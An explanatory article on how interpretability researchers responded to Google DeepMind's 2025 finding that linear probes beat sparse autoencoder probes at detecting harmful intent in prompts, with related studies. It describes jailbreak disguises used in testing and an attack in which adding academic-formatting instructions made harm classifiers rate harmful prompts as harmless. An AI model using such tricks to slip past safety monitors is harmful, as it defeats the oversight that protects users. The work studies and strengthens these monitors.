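# How interpretability researchers responded to Google DeepMind's 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders

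## What sparse autoencoders and linear probes do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will match something a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. A linear probe is a simpler classifier that researchers fit to the same internal activity to detect one property they have already chosen. Both tools belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Much of the work in its "mechanistic" branch, which tries to explain a model's behavior by taking its computation apart, had gone into SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reported that linear probes had beaten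 their SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and that the team would deprioritize fundamental SAE research. Other researchers disagreed about what that result meant, and much of the disagreement stems from how the two tools work and what people had wanted from SAEs.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation with m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads from a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual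 stream as accumulated information, whereas the output of a single component shows only what that component contributed.

Language model activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In some layers each number is the response of one neuron, and neurons that track only one thing seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way, because nothing in a transformer's design makes its individual coordinates special.

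The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. If a model represents each feature (a variable that the model itself uses) as a direction in activation space, it could store many more features than it has dimensions. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too, which is called interference. A model can tolerate interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features will then seldom be active together.

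Elhage's team showed the effect by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features that never take negative values. Their directions have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, projecting the activation onto its own direction gives t, and projecting onto either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative numbers to zero then recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel out and the activation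 is the same as when none is active, so no method could distinguish the two cases.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and there are enough dimensions for both. Bricken's team also found polysemantic neurons in networks trained in a way that ruled out superposition. The assumption that each feature has one direction may itself be too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in some models.

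### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If features are not neurons, researchers need another way to find them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can use SAEs to break the network into parts and then work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept and use linear probes to look for the part that corresponds to it.

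An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets many of the coefficients to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction in activation space. So ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize a loss with two terms:

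loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The squared distance between h and ĥ measures reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The sum of the coefficients is a sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction error. An SAE usually has far more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken's team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

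SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The ReLU version sets negative coefficients to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to push most of the rest to zero as well.
- The TopK version needs no penalty, because it keeps only the K largest coefficients for each activation.
- The JumpReLU version learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes any coefficient below it, and penalizes the number of active latents rather than their total size.

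An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The L1 penalty falls as coefficients shrink, even when the set of active latents stays the same, so SAEs trained with it tend to underestimate how strongly each latent is present. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem.

A toy example shows what the penalty does. Take a two-dimensional activation space and three latents with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. With positive coefficients, there are two ways to build the activation (2.6, 0.8) exactly from just two of these latents:

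| Decomposition | Active latents | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2·d1 + 1·d3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 | 2 | 3.4 |

(Using d2 and d3 alone would require a negative coefficient, which a ReLU SAE cannot produce.) The two have the same reconstruction error, zero, and the same number of active latents, but the sum of coefficients favors d1 with d3.

That answer may not be the right one. If the model had built this activation from 2.6 units of d1 and 0.8 of d2, the L1 penalty would still favor d1 with d3, because it favors the description with the smallest total of coefficients. That description is the true one only if the model's features happen to be arranged suitably. Many authors, including Shi's team, therefore call the units of an SAE "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model uses. Older papers, including Bricken's, call the units features.

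In practice, an SAE computes all the coefficients for an activation in one pass through the encoder, without searching through the possible decompositions. Bricken and colleagues accepted this weak method because it scales to billions of activations and because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later work developed it without testing it.

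Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers find out what a latent responds to by looking at the texts where its coefficient is largest. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, they have a language model compare texts where a latent is strongly active with texts where it is not and propose a description. They can then have a model mark new texts for the described concept and check how well the marks agree with the latent's actual values. This agreement is the autointerpretation score. It measures how good the description is, so a latent can score well even if the model being studied doesn't use it.

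### How a linear probe differs

To build a linear probe for harmful intent, a researcher collects prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them and records the activations at some layer. Fitting the probe means choosing one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 on the harmful prompts and close to 0 on the others. This is ordinary logistic regression. The weights w form a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it. Because w normally draws on every coordinate, researchers also call this a dense probe.

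An SAE probe has the same form but takes the SAE's latents as input instead of the raw activation. A k-sparse probe uses only k of them. To choose these, the researcher can take the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, or fit a probe to all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights and keep the k latents with the largest weights. The researcher then fits a new logistic regression on those k latents alone, which is the final probe. With k = 1, a single latent serves as the detector.

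A linear probe needs labels for each new concept, because fitting w requires the correct answer for every training example. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation itself, so it needs no labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that nobody has to name a concept beforehand. The same SAE can also be used for any number of later questions. An SAE *probe*, however, needs labels just as a dense probe does.

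Peng's team also point out that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. With plenty of labeled data, a dense probe should therefore outperform an SAE probe on examples like those it was trained on. The argument for SAE probes was that they might hold up better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental regularities of the training set, such as a formatting quirk that harmful examples happen to share.

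A successful probe of either kind shows that information about a concept is present in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. According to Shi's survey, even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

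### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Two known quirks of SAEs affect how well a latent can represent a concept. The milder one is feature splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small SAE spreads over several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken's team saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their 512-latent SAE had a single base64 latent. Their 4,096-latent SAE had three, of which one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes readable text. Their 16,384-latent SAE had many more.

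The team interpreted splitting as a gain in resolution, with larger SAEs getting closer to an ideal set of fine-grained features. This fits the base64 case well, because splitting revealed a real distinction between kinds of base64 string that nobody had thought to look for. But splitting can also occur when the data has no finer features. Shi's survey describes an artificial dataset with exactly two underlying components, on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

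Feature absorption is more troublesome. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It occurs when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose the model has a direction for each of these concepts, perpendicular and of length 1, and adds the two together on the token "short". An SAE with one latent per direction needs both latents active on that token, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself, with a penalty of about 1.4, and the "starts with S" latent can stay at zero. This lowers the loss without worsening reconstruction, but the latent that appears to mean "starts with S" is then inactive on some words that start with S.

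Chanin's team first produced absorption in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only in the presence of another. The team then examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent tracked words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1.0 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

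This is good causal evidence for one latent in one SAE. The team also reported absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs it tested, but it used a metric with hand-set thresholds and a single task, identifying a word's first letter, so the measured rates may not carry over to other concepts. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because the exceptions look arbitrary and do not appear among the texts where the latent is most active, which are the ones people examine. On the first-letter task, no single latent in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched an ordinary linear probe.

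### A complete list or a useful tool

By 2024 SAEs had become very large. OpenAI had trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic had trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Gemma Scope contained more than 400 SAEs, and making them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. People had two different hopes for SAEs, and many held a mixture of both.

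The more ambitious hope was for a complete list of a model's concepts. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2022, before the first SAE results on language models. If researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they might be able to say that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, and they might catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on Google DeepMind's post, called this plan "enumerative safety" and suspected that it was why many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs. For the plan to work, the list has to be exhaustive, and each entry has to match what the model computes. A large number of latents doesn't guarantee this. According to the Gemma Scope release, 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

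The other hope was that SAEs would be a practical tool. Bricken's team listed uses that don't require a complete list of features, such as monitoring a model for a particular feature or changing its behavior predictably by changing a feature's value. A latent with some gaps and noise could still be useful for this if simpler methods couldn't do the same job as well or as efficiently. Marks held a version of this view. He doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than approximate interpretability, and had been treating SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

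The same evidence can matter much more for one hope than for the other. Absorption seriously undermines the hope for a complete list of features, but someone who uses SAEs to generate ideas about a model's behavior may be able to work around it. A poor score at detecting harmful intent is direct evidence against using SAEs for that task. How much it counts against the hope for a complete list depends on whether the model has a feature for harmful intent, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it might not.

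## What Google DeepMind tested, found and decided

The harmful-intent experiment arose from the difficulty of evaluating SAEs. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Researchers had instead measured how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0, or how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that a figure such as 90% of performance preserved is "kind of meaningless", because nobody knows what figure would be needed to prevent deception.

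The answer mattered to Google DeepMind's interpretability team because much of its earlier work had focused on SAEs. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes) to disk to train the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released in *Gemma Scope*.

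Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible that was difficult before. So they looked for a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. It had to be objectively measurable and something other people cared about, and SAEs needed a plausible advantage on it. The team would have taken even a score close to the baseline as a good sign, provided the SAE got there in a different way.

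### Why a sparse probe might generalize better

The Google DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data because a sparse SAE probe seemed most likely to have an advantage there.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up from its training set:

- Noise is specific to the training examples and fails even on new examples from the same source.
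- A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but breaks down elsewhere, such as a formatting habit that only one dataset has.
- The true signal holds everywhere.

With enough data, a probe can ignore noise. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance then depends on whether it relies on true signal or on spurious correlations. Both predict the labels in the training data, so that data alone can't determine which the probe relies on.

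The team expected sparsity to give SAE probes an advantage. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and jailbreak language (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). If an SAE gave each of these its own latent or small cluster of latents, a probe limited to a few latents would rely on them and little else, whereas a dense probe can add up many faint cues. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had argued much the same after a two-week research sprint in Nanda's mentoring program, calling SAE latents a "strong inductive bias" for probes. They later added a note saying they were no longer optimistic.

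### How the team set up the test

The labels in this experiment describe what the user wants, so a harmful request is still labelled "harmful" when a jailbreak works and the model complies. The team made the task harder by using jailbreaks to make harmful requests look less harmful, and by writing other prompts that kept the text of a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words.

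| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake because they look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
| Innocuous rewordings | Count the words; skip this item in a list | Repeat in capitals; suggest synonyms |

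This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make generalization harder. It also avoided disguises that added a lot of text, because they slowed the experiments.

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of one of Google's open models. Probes worked most reliably at layer 20. Since a prompt has one activation per token, a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The team tried taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt and reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. The maximum was generally best, but only slightly.

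After disappointing early results, the team worried that its SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so the main results use fine-tuning, which required less compute.

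Two further attempts to help the SAEs made no significant difference. The first reset some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were all "taken". The second added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, which should have helped if the SAEs had merely seen too few harmful requests. However, the authors thought their setup might be too noisy to reveal small effects.

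### What the probes scored

The linear probe left almost no room for improvement, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. The OOD score means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt from that set, the probe ranks them in the wrong order about once in a thousand times.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped considerably. The best latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the linear probe but never matched it.

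The team then tried k-sparse probes with k between 2 and 50, and both of the usual methods for choosing latents gave similar results. The team wrote in its summary that about 20 latents were needed to fit the training data, but in the detailed results it wrote that five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. The sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar data and distinctly worse on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite, that sparse probes would do relatively better on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAEs closed only about half the gap to linear probes.

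There are two ways an SAE probe could lose here. The SAE might have thrown away information that the task needs, or the information might be there but spread over too many latents for a sparse probe to use. To separate them, the team trained an ordinary dense probe on the SAE's *reconstruction* of each activation. This probe has no sparsity limit, so any loss must come from what the SAE failed to rebuild. The table shows how far it fell short of a probe on the original activations:

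| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The authors don't name the metric, but it is presumably AUROC. If so, a drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe misranks about one OOD pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The loss on familiar data is negligible. The SAE therefore kept enough information to separate HarmBench from Alpaca but lost some that carries over to other prompts. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the OOD loss.

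The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, not the share of harmful prompts it detects. When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours described the result as detecting harmful intentions 99.9% of the time, Nanda replied that people would probably be more impressed than they should be. A probe that catches every harmful prompt and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones would have an AUROC of at least 0.999. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, it would still raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Nanda's own main worry was that attackers had worked hard on getting models to comply but had barely had a chance to attack probes.

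Still, the team was surprised by how well the linear probe did, and suggested using such probes to monitor deployed models with little computation. Later work mostly supports this. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. Google DeepMind later deployed probes against misuse in Gemini. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, that fixing this took new designs, and that broad generalization also required more varied training data. The 2025 experiment was unlikely to reveal that weakness with long inputs, because the team had avoided long disguises for harmful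 requests.

### A different result at Anthropic

Smith and colleagues compared their findings with an informal study in which SAEs had done better. In that study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about bioweapons. On synthetic test data, classifiers trained on SAE latents matched or slightly beat those trained on raw activations, but they did slightly worse on a human dataset with a larger model. The SAE classifiers had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

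That result favors SAEs out of distribution on a task that sounds similar, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Anthropic trained its SAEs on data with extra biology text, which improved the classifiers on all the datasets except the human one. The advantage on synthetic data also depended on taking each latent's maximum over the prompt. Smith and colleagues suggest that this mattered less for them because Gemma gathers information about harmfulness at the end of the user's turn, so one token already holds most of what a probe needs. They also suspected that a probe able to learn which tokens to attend to would have done well on their task. They didn't test either idea directly in the post.

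### The question mark in the data

SAEs did prove useful to the team in one way, by helping it find flaws in its data. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers looked at which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that Alpaca, the harmless dataset, contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could therefore score well by treating questions as harmless, without learning anything about harm. The researchers found other formatting differences too, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardized the two datasets to remove them. Nanda later called the initial data "quite bad".

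This complicates the main result, because the linear probe was also trained on the cleaned data. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse on the OOD set. The authors acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, but they didn't report how much the cleaning helped either kind of probe.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that uncleaned data can be a serious problem. The researchers trained probes on seven chat models to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but caught only 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, which was not in their training data. The researchers then used GPT-4o to make malicious prompts innocent while keeping their sentence structure, so that a request for a bomb became a request for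 bread. In tests on three of the models, probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as benign. When GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent versions to remove the tell-tale phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, because the probes had largely learned how malicious prompts are worded.

Wang's result is compatible with the 0.999 AUROC. Her team used the last layer and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even when the ranking that AUROC measures stays fairly good. The training data also differed. Smith's team had included harmless prompts with harmful text inside them, so a probe that only reacted to alarming words would have misclassified them during training. The two studies suggest that the linear probe's success owed a lot to carefully prepared data, which SAE latents had helped Smith's team produce.

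How much credit SAEs deserve for that is less clear. Bricken and Marcus's team had a similar success with a latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to go with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. A comparable attack built from the raw activations worked far less well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. Smith and colleagues, who had used an SAE to find their own false cues, thought they could plausibly have found them that way too, given more time.

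### Why the sparse probes might have failed

After the experiment, the authors were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They offered four explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. In that case a sparse probe would fail even on a perfect SAE whose latents matched the model's concepts exactly.
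- The relevant concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them in a messy form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE altogether, leaving the probe to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The SAE may represent spurious cues as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few latents gives it no reason to prefer the real ones.

The authors guessed that several of these were true at once. If the problem was messy or missing latents, better-trained SAEs might work. If harmful intent has no simple description in terms of the model's concepts, better training won't help, and the authors thought this might point to a fundamental problem with the method. The lack of a simple description might also just reflect the vagueness of "harmful intent", which depends on the values of whoever writes the labels. In that case, though, it would be odd for a linear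 probe to generalize so well.

The reconstruction test gives some support to the idea of missing directions, since a dense probe also lost accuracy when given only the SAE's output. The test doesn't show how the surviving concepts are arranged, so it doesn't rule out the other explanations. The question-mark latent shows that an SAE can represent a spurious cue clearly enough for a probe to use it. One remedy would be to remove such latents by hand before training the probe, but the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and the sparse probes still did worse than dense ones. Cues that nobody noticed may have remained.

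Nanda later combined several of these possibilities in his 80,000 Hours interview. He said the SAE had some related concepts but not the one the team wanted. He allowed that the SAE might be working correctly and that the model might not have that concept. For practical purposes he didn't much mind, because a linear probe could still combine the related concepts into the right direction.

### What the team decided

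In their summary, the team wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would explore other directions but keep SAEs as one of their tools. They said they were not committing to give up on SAEs, did not think them useless, and were not telling everyone else to stop working on them. But they thought SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon, and plausibly never would be. They also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", since the hope of a transformative effect had been the best justification for investing so much in them.

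The same post contains a good example of the kind of work the team was setting aside. Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens and are hard to interpret, and the usual L0 penalty does little to prevent them. In an SAE with 100 latents, for example, L0 is 1 if each latent is active on 1% of tokens, but it is also 1 if one latent is active on every token and the others never are. The team added a penalty based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. The new penalty largely removed the high-frequency latents while making reconstruction modestly worse.

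But the team could not tell whether they had made the SAE better. The penalty might have removed meaningful latents, or split each uninterpretable latent into several that were just as hard to interpret. Autointerpretation scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but generally favored the new penalty when latents that were active more often got more weight. The team hadn't tried the new SAEs on probing or steering, and without a downstream task it is hard to know how useful such an improvement is.

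The probing results were only one reason for the decision. The DeepMind team called them "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and cited other negative findings from around the same time. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones. Farrell and colleagues had reported poor results for SAEs at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), as had Wu and colleagues for steering in a comparison called AxBench. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior. The few clear wins, such as one by Karvonen and colleagues, mostly involved niche settings and simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern used in text searches). Known flaws such as feature absorption added to the team's doubts. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step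 forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

This argument from accumulated evidence is reasonable, but the pieces of evidence are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni's team, so the closest match to the Google DeepMind result came partly from the same people. The team also disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent test. In an exchange that Marks copied below the post, Nanda wrote that he had not changed his mind "solely" because of that test. He would have been content with an SAE probe that did slightly worse than the linear probe, but he took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

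The authors were more hopeful about using SAEs to explore a model or dataset when nobody knows what to look for. They mentioned auditing models, generating hypotheses about labeled text and debugging mysterious failures. For people who wanted to keep improving SAEs, they recommended less work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practice. They found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because a modest change to the training loss seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. They also thought cheaper training would be valuable, even with some loss of quality, for anyone who wanted a useful tool and not a definitive list of features.

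The team planned to study the differences between related models, models deliberately trained to be deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to SAE research if a particularly important and tractable direction appeared or if others made significant progress on the core problems. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the announcement "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misunderstood him as saying that SAEs don't work.

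## Other comparisons of SAE probes with ordinary probes

The comparisons below all use different data to test Google DeepMind's broader claim that SAE probes don't beat ordinary probes, even in conditions that should favor them. None is a rerun of the harmful-intent experiment with the same prompts, jailbreaks, model and SAEs, which would check whether the original measurements hold up. An outside team could not do an exact rerun without help, because Smith and colleagues drew part of their OOD set from an internal chat dataset.

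Most of the evidence supports Google DeepMind's negative results, but it is more mixed and less independent than the number of papers suggests. The largest study shares two authors with the Google DeepMind post. Teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Harvard found that SAE probes did better on some tasks, but all three left out a type of baseline that had removed much of the SAEs' advantage elsewhere. Several of the studies came out before March 2025, so they were not responses to the announcement.

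### The study of 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20.

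They applied five baseline methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs of three sizes, which ranged from about 16,000 latents to about a million.

With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe is bound to win somewhere by luck, so picking winners by their test scores could make SAEs look useful when they weren't. The team therefore used a "quiver of arrows" test, which asked whether someone who already had the five baselines would do better by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the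 SAE probes added, and measured the SAE probes' contribution as the difference in test AUROC.

Adding an option can lower the test score under this rule. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The rule would pick the SAE probe, and the test score would fall from 0.90 to 0.88. Something like this happened when data was plentiful and balanced: the rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The team acknowledges that adding several SAE probes at once biases the comparison against SAEs, because it gives them more chances of a lucky validation score. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression when the team compared the two directly.

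The team had expected SAE probes to lose in easy conditions. The real test was four harder ones:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
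| Shifted data | Altered test texts for eight datasets | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

(The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it was a poor guide to which method to choose.)

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, even though the rule chose them for up to 40 datasets in a condition. With very few examples, many of those choices were ties in which several methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers had decided to break ties in favor of SAE probes. They repeated these three tests, but not the shifted-data test, on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from a different group, and again found no benefit.

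### Why SAE probes failed on shifted data

SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression on shifted data, the condition closest to the harmful-intent experiment. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from only eight datasets with 300 test examples each, and three of the eight shifts were changes of language. But Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why the SAE probes failed, which makes this part of the study more informative than the scores alone.

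They first checked whether the probes were relying on spurious latents. For three tasks on which SAE probes did badly, they took the eight latents that best separated the two classes and had a language model describe them. A second model ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked latents. This raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the method failed on the third. Both gains were small compared with the drop in the probes' performance under the shift.

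The "living room" task suggested a better explanation. One latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. So the latent wasn't spurious, but it tracked an English phrase and not the idea of a living room. Smith's team had suggested that an SAE might learn the right concepts in a messy form, and this is a clear case of it.

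The written descriptions were also unreliable on the same task. Of the eight latents, the one that did best on the French texts had a description about laboratory equipment, and the ranking model had put it last. Its AUROC was only 0.65, so this may only mean that all eight performed poorly.

### What the authors concluded, and how independent they were

In the earlier, more optimistic post, which drew on about 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels, the two lead authors, had recommended SAE probes for scarce or mislabeled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they report that as they extended the work, SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the two had tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

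That makes it unlikely that the authors were looking for a negative result. But the study isn't independent confirmation of Google DeepMind's result, because Nanda was its primary senior author. It appeared in February 2025, a month before the Google DeepMind post. The benchmark is now available as a Python package called *sae-probes*, so others can extend the work fairly easily.

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the study had used the same layer for every task. The model might represent a concept with a few clean features at one layer and not at another. A dense probe at the wrong layer can still combine many weak cues, while a probe limited to a few latents can use fewer of them. The objection has some merit, because the team chose layer 20 for the baselines' performance there. Someone replied that this did favor ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big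 difference. The study did not test SAE probes across a range of layers.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether better SAEs would change the result. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, they compared eight designs, from the original 2023 ReLU version to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

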